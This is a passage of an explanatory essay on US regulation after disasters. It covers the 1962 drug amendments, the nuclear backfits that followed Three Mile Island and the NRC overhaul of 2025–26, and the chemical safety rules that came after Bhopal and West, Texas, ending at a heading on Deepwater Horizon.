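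Wardell's work popularised the term "drug lag" for the delay before Americans could get medicines already in use abroad. British doctors widely prescribed some drugs that were unavailable in the United States, and many doctors at a leading American teaching hospital had never heard of them. Wardell concluded that Britain had gained by having effective drugs sooner and had suffered little extra harm from side effects. The twelve new chemical entities that the FDA approved in 1975 had taken an average of more than eight years to go from the first application for human testing to approval.

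The FDA also argued that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant, and that major advances had continued at a steady rate since the 1950s. Whether this is true depends on which of the FDA's own lists of important advances is used. Grabowski compared four lists, drawn up between 1971 and 1974. For drugs introduced in 1959, the 1971 list has 21 important advances and the 1974 list has four. On the 1971 list, the average number of important advances fell from about 17 a year in 1959–62 to about nine in 1963–70, while on the 1974 list it stayed a little above four. Grabowski concluded that regulation was one of the main causes of the decline in new drugs, but that other factors had contributed.

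### How many of the old drugs worked?

The amendments also applied to drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and expert panels started work in 1966. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with more than 3,400 products and found 1,051 of them, about three in ten, ineffective.

This is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's claim that waste on ineffective drugs was trivial. Part of the explanation is that his main calculation covered only new chemical entities. Before 1962 companies also introduced about 300 other new products a year, seven times the number of new chemical entities, and most were combinations of existing drugs. Peltzman left these products out because the data gave contradictory results, though he acknowledged that the American Medical Association was especially critical of combinations. The review included them,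 and it counted products regardless of how much people spent on them. Most new chemical entities may therefore have worked even though a large share of the products on pharmacy shelves did not.

The review also casts doubt on Peltzman's assumption that four years of use would reveal a drug's true value. Many patients get better without treatment, and others feel better because they expect to, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for decades and still see many recoveries. Controlled trials exist because of this problem. Some of the products that failed the review had been on sale since the 1940s. A stable market share may show that doctors were still satisfied with a drug, but that is weaker evidence of its value than Peltzman needed.

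Hooper and Henderson argue more broadly that the law has caused deaths for six decades by preventing the development of useful drugs. They cite estimates that the cost of developing an approved drug, adjusted for inflation, rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. The law's central requirement stayed much the same over that period, so the 1962 amendments cannot fully explain the fourteenfold increase. Later FDA demands, harder-to-treat diseases and competition from good older drugs may all have contributed.

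### What Congress and the FDA later loosened

For thirty years the main complaint about the system was delay, partly because of a shortage of staff. Distillations, a history of science magazine, argues that Congress has repeatedly given the FDA new duties without the money to carry them out, and that the agency has turned to drug companies for help. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The FDA used the fees to hire reviewers and agreed to deadlines. Alan Goldhammer, who worked on the programme from the industry side, wrote in a comment on Econlib that the agency met its targets more than 90% of the time.

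The FDA relaxed the evidence requirement itself in the same year, under pressure from AIDS patients who could not wait for long trials. Under "accelerated approval", a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if trials show an effect on something likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size, but it has to confirm the benefit afterwards. The prediction can turn out to be wrong. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in this way because it reduced protein deposits in the brain. The agency's outside advisers had opposed approval, European regulators rejected the drug, and its maker later abandoned it.

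The number of trials required has fallen too. The FDA had read the 1962 law as normally requiring two successful trials, and in 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one along with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one trial would be the default. In late 2025 they had also proposed letting results from a few patients replace a randomised trial for treatments tailored to very rare genetic conditions, if there was a good biological reason to expect the treatment to work.

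The core of the 1962 law has survived these changes. A company still has to show that a new drug works and get FDA approval before selling it, and trials on people still need the agency's permission. Congress and the FDA have reduced the waiting and the amount of proof required, the two burdens that Peltzman and Wardell had complained about. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide itself under these rules for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors and patients register and that women who could become pregnant take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception.

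## Three Mile Island and the cost of rebuilding nuclear safety

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 destroyed a reactor but did little measurable harm to anyone's health. It still led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, to demand changes at every nuclear plant in the country. Many of these were backfits, the industry's term for changes required at plants already built. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962, by contrast, mainly affected products that companies had yet to sell. Construction costs had been climbing steeply for years before the accident, although many people have blamed it for making American nuclear power too expensive.

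### A stuck valve

Early on March 28, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another gauge led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half the core melted.

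The containment building held in most of the dangerous radioactive material. The NRC estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, as regulators usually assume, that exposure would cause about one extra cancer death among the two million, more than 300,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. Most later studies found no clear increase in cancer, though a few researchers dispute this. The immediate harm was fear. Two days into the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

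A few specialists already knew about this kind of failure. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers by sending an instruction telling operators when to leave the pumps running. This would have cost little, but the company had not done it by March 1979.

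### The investigations and the new requirements

A commission appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, reported in October 1979. The NRC hired a lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead a separate inquiry, which reported in January 1980. Both found serious faults in the regulator as well as the plant. *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, quotes Rogovin's group as calling the NRC's overall management controls "nonexistent". Kemeny's commission found that the NRC's main offices exchanged little information and that none was responsible for how a plant's systems worked together. It wanted to replace the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter and Congress kept the five-member commission and gave its chairman more power.

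The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year while it worked out what to change. It published an action plan in May 1980 and, that November, a document called NUREG-0737 that listed the items it had approved and told utilities how to carry them out. Along with a new emergency planning rule, these were the main requirements:

- **Operators.** Utilities had to train them better, partly on simulators, and rewrite their emergency procedures. Each shift also needed a technical adviser with engineering training.
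- **Control rooms.** Utilities had to review the layout of their controls and displays, and fit instruments that showed directly whether a relief valve was open.
- **Emergency planning.** Utilities and local governments had to prepare detailed plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. Each utility also needed an emergency operations facility outside the reactor buildings, from which it could coordinate with officials.
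- **Checking the core.** Plants had to be able to analyse a sample of reactor cooling water within an hour of an accident starting. Radiation had prevented the operators at Three Mile Island from doing this for several days, so they did not know how badly they had damaged the fuel.

These remedies matched the accident better than the effectiveness requirement of 1962 matched thalidomide. Each addressed something that had gone wrong in Pennsylvania, and the valve indicator would have addressed the central mistake. The NRC could impose them without new legislation because it already had very wide authority to set safety standards. That made the response fast, but it also meant that nobody had to add up the cost of the whole package first.

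### Why rival utilities paid for their own inspectors

Kemeny's commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant and grade how well the staff run it. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but the companies' chief executives hear the grades together at a meeting.

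A firm does not usually pay to improve its competitors, but an accident at any nuclear plant threatened the whole industry. There were about 70 licensed reactors in 1979. If one more meltdown would turn the public against nuclear power, a utility with a single reactor depended on the safety of roughly 69 others it did not control. Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this situation. The utilities also hoped that a credible safety system of their own would keep the NRC from writing more rules.

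It helped that utilities hardly competed with one another. Most had a regional monopoly, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. Utilities could also usually recover their INPO dues through electricity rates. There were only a few dozen of them, and under Mancur Olson's theory small groups should find it easier to organise. The industry's mutual insurer, founded soon after the accident, required its members to belong to INPO, which added a financial penalty for staying out.

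Peer pressure still depended on the NRC's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but little changed. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

### What the backfits cost

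The best early figures come from two utilities, Duke Power and Commonwealth Edison. They appear in an industry paper that James Tourtellotte, who led the NRC's task force on regulatory reform, sent to the commissioners in January 1983. The table below (from Tourtellotte 1983, in *Backfitting Impact Costs*) shows what the utilities had spent at four power stations by mid-1982, after the stations received their operating licences.

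| Station | Three Mile Island lessons | Other NRC requirements | Utility's own changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee (3 reactors) | $21.4 million | $142.4 million | $15.2 million | $179 million |
| Dresden (3 reactors) | $18 million | $106 million | $35 million | $159 million |
| Quad Cities (2 reactors) | $16 million | $95 million | $24 million | $135 million |
| Zion (2 reactors) | $26 million | $41 million | $17 million | $84 million |

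These sums are large for plants of this age. Duke had built all three Oconee reactors in South Carolina for $493 million, though in dollars that were worth more, and it expected to spend another $121 million on NRC requirements. But changes based on the lessons of Three Mile Island made up only 12% of what it had spent on backfits so far.

The Three Mile Island items on Duke's itemised list included $5.9 million for emergency feedwater pumps, $3.5 million for a simulator and $0.7 million for a system to alert the public. The control room review cost about $100,000. Duke spent far more on a backup facility for shutting the reactors down safely ($58.7 million) and on checking and repairing pipe supports (about $28 million). It also counted $11.3 million of extra office space as a cost imposed by the NRC.

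Utilities told an NRC task force that by the end of 1982 they had spent $520 million on Three Mile Island requirements at 35 reactors and about $1.5 billion on other NRC backfits. That is $14.9 million and $42.8 million per reactor, so the Three Mile Island requirements made up roughly a quarter of the total. GAO calculated that, if these reactors were typical, the industry had spent about $5 billion on backfits at all 85 operating plants.

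The accident's share of the costs may be more than a quarter. Much of the work was unfinished in 1982, and Duke had no cost figures for its extra operator training or its shift advisers. The accident probably also made the NRC stricter about problems unrelated to relief valves, and the utilities would have counted those costs as "other" spending. But some of the "other" spending followed a different accident, a seven-hour fire in 1975 that disabled critical safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The NRC issued detailed fire standards the next year and made them binding in 1980.

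Some of this spending was meant to bring plants up to the standard utilities had originally promised. GAO looked at why the NRC had required $343 million of changes at seven reactors. About 35% of the money went on requirements meant to make plants comply with their existing licences, 23% on correcting faults in the approved designs and 39% on raising safety above the earlier standard. But some of the compliance money paid for inspections that found nothing wrong. One utility spent over $3 million studying the anchor bolts on its pipe supports and concluded that they were fine.

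### Costs were rising before 1979

The reactors still under construction were a bigger financial problem than the finished ones. The industry paper claimed that new NRC requirements accounted for about 40% of their cost, based on a comparison of old and new plants.

Oconee, which Duke had mostly built before 1974, cost $185 per kilowatt of capacity, or $445 in 1982 dollars after also adjusting for the number of reactors at the site. Duke expected its unfinished Catawba plant to cost $1,469 per kilowatt on the same basis, which is $1,024 more. The paper assumed that NRC requirements had caused 60% of the difference, about $614 per kilowatt, or 42% of Catawba's expected cost. It called the 60% assumption conservative but did not explain how it was derived.

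The NRC's cost analysts replied in *A Review of "Nuclear Power Plant Backfitting and Regulatory Impact Costs"* (1983) that the comparison ignored other reasons for the increase. Borrowing had become much more expensive since Oconee's construction. Catawba was also taking about 14 years from application to operation, against 7.5 for Oconee, so interest had longer to build up. New rules had caused some of this delay, but utilities had also slowed their own projects because they were short of money and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. If regulation caused none of the interest, its share of Catawba's cost fell to 29%. If it caused half, the share was 35%.

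The staff's figures are better than the industry's, but they are not an independent estimate, because the staff kept the 60% assumption. As a cleaner test, the staff suggested running a computer cost model on a 1974 design and a current one, with the same interest rate and construction time. None of these percentages isolates the effect of Three Mile Island, because they cover everything the NRC had changed since about 1973.

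Cooper (2012), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate*, assembled data on 251 American reactors that utilities had built or planned. By 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had cancelled more reactor capacity than they had completed. Cooper, who is sceptical of nuclear power's economics, found that stricter safety rules were associated with higher costs, longer construction and a lower chance that a utility would finish the plant. The period after the accident was separately associated with cancellation, but he reports no separate association with cost. The accident may still have raised costs indirectly, since it led to some of the stricter rules.

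Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled a longer series in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They used "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest to pay. For American reactors begun between about 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, this cost nearly tripled after inflation. The series dates each reactor by when its construction began, so without the limit on finishing dates, a plant begun in 1970 and completed in 1985 would count as an early one even though it had to meet the later rules. Reactors under construction in 1979 cost far more still.

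Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler criticized the study in a 2017 reply. They argued that overnight cost leaves out the expense of slow construction, and that including early experimental and demonstration reactors makes the history look better than it was. They also accused Lovering and her colleagues of choosing data selectively. These are serious objections to the study's more hopeful conclusion, that costs have risen less or even fallen in some other countries, but they hardly affect the point about Three Mile Island. Koomey's data also show American costs rising before 1979, and he has argued elsewhere that the accident was not the main cause of the industry's trouble.

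In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke plant costs into parts and found that over half the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising labour, rather than from reactor hardware. Safety rules can raise soft costs too, because a site needs more engineers and inspectors if the design keeps changing during construction. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but the study attributed only part of that increase to safety regulation.

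The accident made an existing problem worse, especially at half-built plants, where a new requirement could mean redoing finished work while interest accumulated on what the utility had already borrowed. Nobody has convincingly separated the accident's effect from those of high interest rates, poor management and rules that were already on the way.

### Who paid

Customers paid for most of the backfits. State commissions set electricity rates so that a utility could recover its operating and equipment costs and earn a return on its investment. Suppose a utility spends $50 million on a backfit, and regulators spread the cost over 20 years and allow a 10% return. In the first year, customers pay $2.5 million towards the equipment and a $5 million return on the investment. If the plant produces 5 billion kilowatt-hours that year, the backfit adds 0.15 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour.

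This gave utilities less reason to resist a backfit than a manufacturer in a competitive market would have. They worried more about delay, because an idle plant earns nothing. According to GAO, when NRC staff reviewing a plant's licence questioned whether it needed an extra safety measure, the utility would usually install it rather than wait for a formal answer. Two utilities installed instruments costing about $100,000 per plant for this reason, and the NRC later decided that the risk in question was insignificant.

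Shareholders were not completely protected. During the 1980s, state commissions judged billions of dollars of construction spending imprudent and refused to let utilities charge customers for it. The owner of Three Mile Island, General Public Utilities, had financial trouble much sooner. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reports that it faced a bill of $500–600 million to decontaminate and repair the damaged reactor. It also had to buy expensive replacement power, much of it from oil-burning plants, which its rates did not cover at first. State regulators eventually approved increases but stopped the company from earning a return on its investment in the plant's reactors. The clean-up alone eventually cost about $1 billion, and insurers, other utilities and the federal and state governments all contributed.

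### The 1985 backfit rule

The NRC's rule on backfits dated from 1970. It allowed the agency to order a backfit that would provide "substantial additional protection", but set no standard for judging this. Officials told GAO that the agency had invoked the rule only once, in 1973, when the owner of Indian Point 1 in New York closed the reactor rather than pay for the changes. Otherwise the staff made demands through guides, bulletins and conversations during licence reviews. The NRC's top staff official said there were as many as 87 ways to send a utility a new requirement.

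Some of these demands may have reduced safety. The NRC found that one revised test of emergency diesel generators, which supply a plant with power if the grid fails, had made the generators less reliable. After senior officials met with 12 utilities in 1981, the agency concluded that the pace of new requirements had created a potential safety problem, because companies were postponing major maintenance to comply. That year it set up a committee of senior managers to review proposed backfits, but staff continued to impose some without review, partly because they disagreed about what counted as a backfit.

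A rule that took effect in October 1985 defined a backfit as any new or amended regulation, or new staff interpretation, that the NRC imposed after approving construction. The agency had to show in a written analysis that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that this increase justified the direct and indirect costs. Suppose a backfit would cut a reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the reactor has 20 years left to run, and an accident would do $10 billion of damage. The expected benefit is 0.00005 × 20 × $10 billion, or $10 million, so the backfit could pass if it cost $5 million but not if it cost $50 million.

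The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the NRC, challenged the rule in court because it made backfits harder. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because it seemed to let the NRC consider costs when deciding what adequate protection of the public required, which the Atomic Energy Act did not allow. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988, clarifying that it can order a change regardless of cost if the change is necessary for adequate protection or to make a plant comply with its existing obligations. The cost test applies to improvements beyond that.

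This limited future requirements but did not roll back the ones that followed the accident. By the time it took effect, utilities had already paid for many of the Three Mile Island changes and had little to gain from undoing them. The training, control-room improvements, emergency plans and INPO all remained in place.

### The overhaul ordered in 2025

Four decades later, the pressure to loosen the rules came from demand for new reactors. President Trump wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply data centres. In May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, as quoted in National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The deadline was November 23, 2026. In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting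 EO deadline* (2026).

The largest proposal, on reactor licensing and oversight, came out in July 2026. The NRC claims it could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) goes through its main provisions. Several concern matters that Three Mile Island had made urgent, or that the 1985 rule had tried to settle:

- The NRC would rewrite its emergency planning requirements to make them more flexible.
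- It would set new thresholds for design changes that the agency itself initiates.
- Utilities could renew an operating licence for 40 years at a time instead of 20.
- Companies could put a reactor in a more densely populated area if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it.

A second proposal would drop the principle that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even where they are already within the legal limits. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) notes that the limits themselves would not change. The industry has long complained that the principle is costly and vague. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change makes the rules clearer without lowering safety standards,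 and that he does not expect existing reactors to alter much. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that the NRC still accepts that any dose carries some risk, so allowing higher doses would cause more cancers to save the industry money. Both could be right about existing plants if operators keep their current practices, in which case the change would mainly affect how much shielding companies build into new plants.

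The NRC was not going to finish all of this on time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), dated September 1, listed the final radiation rule for February 17, 2027 and the main reactor rule for February 26, about three months after the deadline. The agency also proposed further changes in September 2026, which would cover existing plants as well as new applicants, according to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

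The NRC completed some narrower rules in the autumn. One lets companies seeking a commercial licence reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense departments. The NRC called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Another, published on November 3, sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence.

On November 17 the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years and would no longer cover emergency preparedness outside the plant. It would also lose its authority to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Kemeny's commission had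 wanted the committee to be able to start the rulemaking process, though it thought the committee should not have to review every licence application. The NRC expects to save about $390,000 a year. The change takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17.

The NRC is losing experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that employees are leaving at a higher rate than normal and that a White House budget plan would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

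## Bhopal and the slow arrival of US chemical safety rules

The NRC could order costly changes soon after Three Mile Island because it already licensed every American reactor. No US agency had similar control over chemical plants in December 1984, when a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Within two years Congress made American companies disclose the dangerous chemicals they kept. Detailed federal rules on running plants safely, which cost much more, came only in 1992 and 1996.

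### The leak at Bhopal

The Bhopal plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It made pesticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that evaporates easily. On the night of December 2, water got into a tank of MIC and started a reaction that heated it until a safety valve gave way, and more than 40 tons escaped. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the plant had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit to use elsewhere, that the device for neutralising escaping gas was turned off, and that the flare meant to burn off the rest had not worked for three months. Broughton puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800 and cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Learning from the past to plan for the future* gives higher figures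 of 8,000 to 10,000 deaths that night and more than 25,000 by 1994. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, and its share price rose 7% on the news. Families of the dead received $2,200 on average.

### The leak in West Virginia

Union Carbide also made MIC at Institute, West Virginia. After Bhopal, it stopped production there for five months, spent about $5 million on safety equipment, and said a similar disaster could not happen at the plant. But in January 1985, Representative Henry Waxman released a 1984 company memo that warned of a "runaway reaction" in the plant's storage tanks. The Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had just counted 28 MIC leaks at Institute between 1980 and 1984.

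The next accident involved a different chemical, aldicarb oxime, which is an ingredient of the pesticide aldicarb. Union Carbide had moved aldicarb production to Institute in May 1985 so that it would no longer have to ship MIC to another plant. On August 11 aldicarb oxime broke down in a reactor that the company was using as a storage tank, and a toxic cloud drifted over nearby homes. Nobody died, but Coppock reports in *Communicating Corporate Disaster* that hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28.

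The accident showed how little people outside the company knew about its chemicals. The shift supervisor did not know exactly what had escaped, so he ran a computer simulation for MIC, which wrongly predicted that the cloud would stay within the plant. Eleven minutes after the leak began, the plant alerted the county but could not identify the material. The plant's doctor told hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a very minor irritant, although Union Carbide had told a congressional subcommittee in a memo the year before that it belonged in the most toxic of four categories. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that EPA officials had not known about the company's own toxicity tests.

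### Disclosure came first

President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal and 14 months after the leak at Institute. Congress had attached it to a bill renewing Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The final bill passed the House by 386 to 27 and the Senate by 88 to 8. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) attributes the Act to both leaks.

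Companies had to report the hazardous chemicals they stored, used and released, and local committees had to plan for emergencies. Complying was probably cheap compared with the later rules, because plants didn't have to change their equipment. The Act addressed the confusion at Institute fairly directly. It did much less about the causes of Bhopal, where the main problem was that the safety systems were not working.

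Disclosure could still put pressure on a company. In 1994 chemical companies around Institute presented their worst-case accident scenarios to the public at a workshop. Rhône-Poulenc, which had bought the Institute plant, modeled a leak of all 253,600 pounds of MIC in its underground tank, roughly three times what escaped at Bhopal. According to the National Academies' *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience*, the gas could have threatened lives nine miles away.

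### The rules that changed how plants worked

In November 1990 Congress revised the Clean Air Act and included provisions on chemical accidents. These directed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers with a process safety standard, and the EPA to protect the surrounding public. They also created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not write rules.

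| Measure | What a plant had to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right-to-know act, 1986 | Report its chemicals and take part in local emergency planning | Mostly paperwork and staff time |
| Clean Air Act Amendments, 1990 | Follow the rules that OSHA and EPA would write | Depended on those rules |
| OSHA process safety standard, 1992 | Manage the hazards of each dangerous process | $638 million a year, estimated for the 1990 proposal |
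| EPA Risk Management Program, 1996 | Analyse its worst case, prevent accidents and file a plan | $144 million net in the first year, with net benefits later |

Under OSHA's standard, a company has to study what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, train its workers, maintain critical equipment and investigate accidents and near misses. It also has to review the safety of any significant change before making it. Under such a rule, managers at Bhopal would have had to consider what might happen if they drained the coolant from the refrigeration unit.

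OSHA expected its proposal to cover about 28,000 plants, at an average cost of roughly $23,000 a year each. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* reports that the agency estimated the economic benefits at $404.5 million a year and expected the rules to prevent about 200 deaths annually. If the benefit figure excluded the value of the lives saved, the annual shortfall of $233 million comes to about $1.2 million for each death prevented.

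EPA's programme requires a plant to work out how far its worst possible release could spread, list its accidents over the previous five years and coordinate with local emergency services. It must update its plan every five years. For the most dangerous processes, the prevention requirements are almost identical to OSHA's, so many plants were already paying for much of what EPA required, which may help explain EPA's lower cost estimate. GAO notes that EPA expected the benefits to greatly exceed the costs in every year after the first.

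### Why the costly rules took longer

Cost was probably one reason for the delay. Another was that in 1984 nobody had a detailed process safety rule ready for Congress to pass. The industry in effect spent the next five years developing the proposal that regulators then made compulsory. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers started work on guidelines early in 1985 and set up a Center for Chemical Process Safety that September with nearly 40 companies as members. The center published its 12 elements of process safety management in 1989. OSHA proposed its standard the following year, and the final version had 14 elements.

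The accident provisions were also delayed because they were part of a broader revision of the Clean Air Act, which Congress failed to pass throughout the 1980s. In October 1989, an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers, so Bhopal was not the only disaster behind OSHA's 1990 proposal.

Congress gave EPA until November 1993 to write the public-safety rule, but the agency did not finish until June 1996, and plants had another three years to comply. The rule therefore took full effect about 14 and a half years after the Bhopal leak.

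Neither agency required companies to keep less of a dangerous chemical, even though a plant that stores no MIC cannot leak it. The National Research Council observes that these management rules generally assume the hazard already exists and that the company has accepted it. Some companies went further voluntarily. DuPont, which had bought MIC from the plant at Institute, developed a process that used up the chemical almost as soon as it formed, so it did not need to store any.

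The Institute plant kept storing MIC for another quarter of a century. In 2008 an explosion killed two workers in a part of the plant that had its own MIC tank. Bayer, which by then owned the plant, announced that it would cut the maximum amount in storage by 80%. It gave up making MIC there in March 2011, after residents won a court order temporarily blocking a restart.

### West, Texas, and the repeated revision of EPA's rule

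On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules that August. EPA has since revised the Risk Management Program three times and proposed a fourth revision:

| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Obama | Added requirements on safer technology, outside audits, investigations, emergency exercises and public information |
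| December 2019 | Trump | Removed most of the new prevention requirements and some of the disclosure |
| March 2024 | Biden | Restored many of the 2017 requirements and expanded some |
| February 2026 | Trump | Proposed to remove or weaken many of the 2024 requirements |

The 2017 amendments did not match the accident well, because they left ammonium nitrate off the programme's list of covered chemicals. A depot that stored nothing else would still have been exempt. The amendments also had little practical effect. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) says that their key provisions were paused and most never came into force.

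The 2026 proposal would save about $235–242 million a year, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). About 85% of the gross savings come from cutting back the 2024 requirements on safer technology. Those required plants to look for less dangerous chemicals, equipment or methods, some plants to assess whether these were practicable, and some to adopt them. The adoption requirement accounts for about $168 million a year. EPA would keep the initial search requirement for newly built processes of the most dangerous kind. The costliest requirements in dispute are therefore those on reducing the hazard itself, which the 1990s rules left to companies.

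EPA mainly argues that no specific data show that the requirements it wants to remove would reduce accidents. It is reasonable to ask for such data on a rule that costs over $200 million a year, but the policy reversals have made them hard to collect. Most of the 2017 provisions never took effect, and Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) points out that the compliance deadline for the 2024 rule had not yet arrived. Major accidents are also rare enough that a useful rule might need many years to show a clear effect.

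EPA accepted comments until May 11, 2026. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule later in the year, but in October the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda still listed it as a proposal. EPA did complete two narrower changes that autumn:

- The Clean Air Act puts a general duty on companies to prevent chemical accidents. A rule published in September says that this duty is not among the requirements that a plant's operating permit has to cover. The Risk Management Program still is, as National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026) explains.
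- In October EPA gave plants near water three more years, until June 2030, to prepare plans for their worst chemical spills. National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026) notes that the underlying obligation remains.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The Trump administration has also tried to abolish the Chemical Safety Board. By January 2026 it had asked Congress to do so in five budget requests, and Congress had refused each time. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reports that the board received $14 million to operate until the end of September.

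The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, lobbied to keep the board. It told reporters that the board's reports were a valuable resource, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. Companies have good reason to support the board because it studies accidents at taxpayers' expense and cannot fine them or write rules.

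On May 26, 2026, a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board sent a team to investigate. OPB (2026) reported that if Congress adopted the administration's latest budget, the board might run out of money before the team finished.

### Fading memory or changes of administration?

Fading memory of disasters can explain only some of EPA's revisions to its rule. If it explained them all, the rule would have become stricter soon after a disaster and looser as people forgot it. The 2017 and 2019 changes fit this pattern, but EPA tightened the rule in 2024, almost 11 years after West. The summer of 2026 is also a poor fit, because lawyers still expected EPA to finish loosening the rule less than three months after 11 people had died at Longview.

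Changes of administration explain the direction of all four revisions. EPA traces the 2017 and 2024 rules and the 2026 proposal to presidential orders. The offshore drilling rules that followed Deepwater Horizon have also changed with the party in power.

These changes hurt the stricter side more because rules take so long to write. EPA issued the 2017 rule more than three years after Obama's order and the 2024 rule more than three years after Biden's. Plants then needed time to comply, so much of the work fell after the next election, and a new administration could cancel the requirements before most companies had spent much on them. Loosening a rule also takes years, but companies do not need to install anything before the looser rule takes effect. If the presidency keeps changing parties every four years, plants may rarely have to meet the stricter version, even if each party writes half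 of the rules.

Public attention probably matters more to whether Congress acts. Reagan signed the 1986 Act and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, signed the 1990 amendments, both with broad support in Congress. A president cannot repeal those laws by executive order, and the 2026 proposal would leave the basic programme from 1996 in place. The explosion in West killed far fewer people than Bhopal, and Congress passed no comparable law after it, so the new protections depended on an agency rule that the next administration could rewrite.

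## Deepwater Horizon and the rules that were revised again

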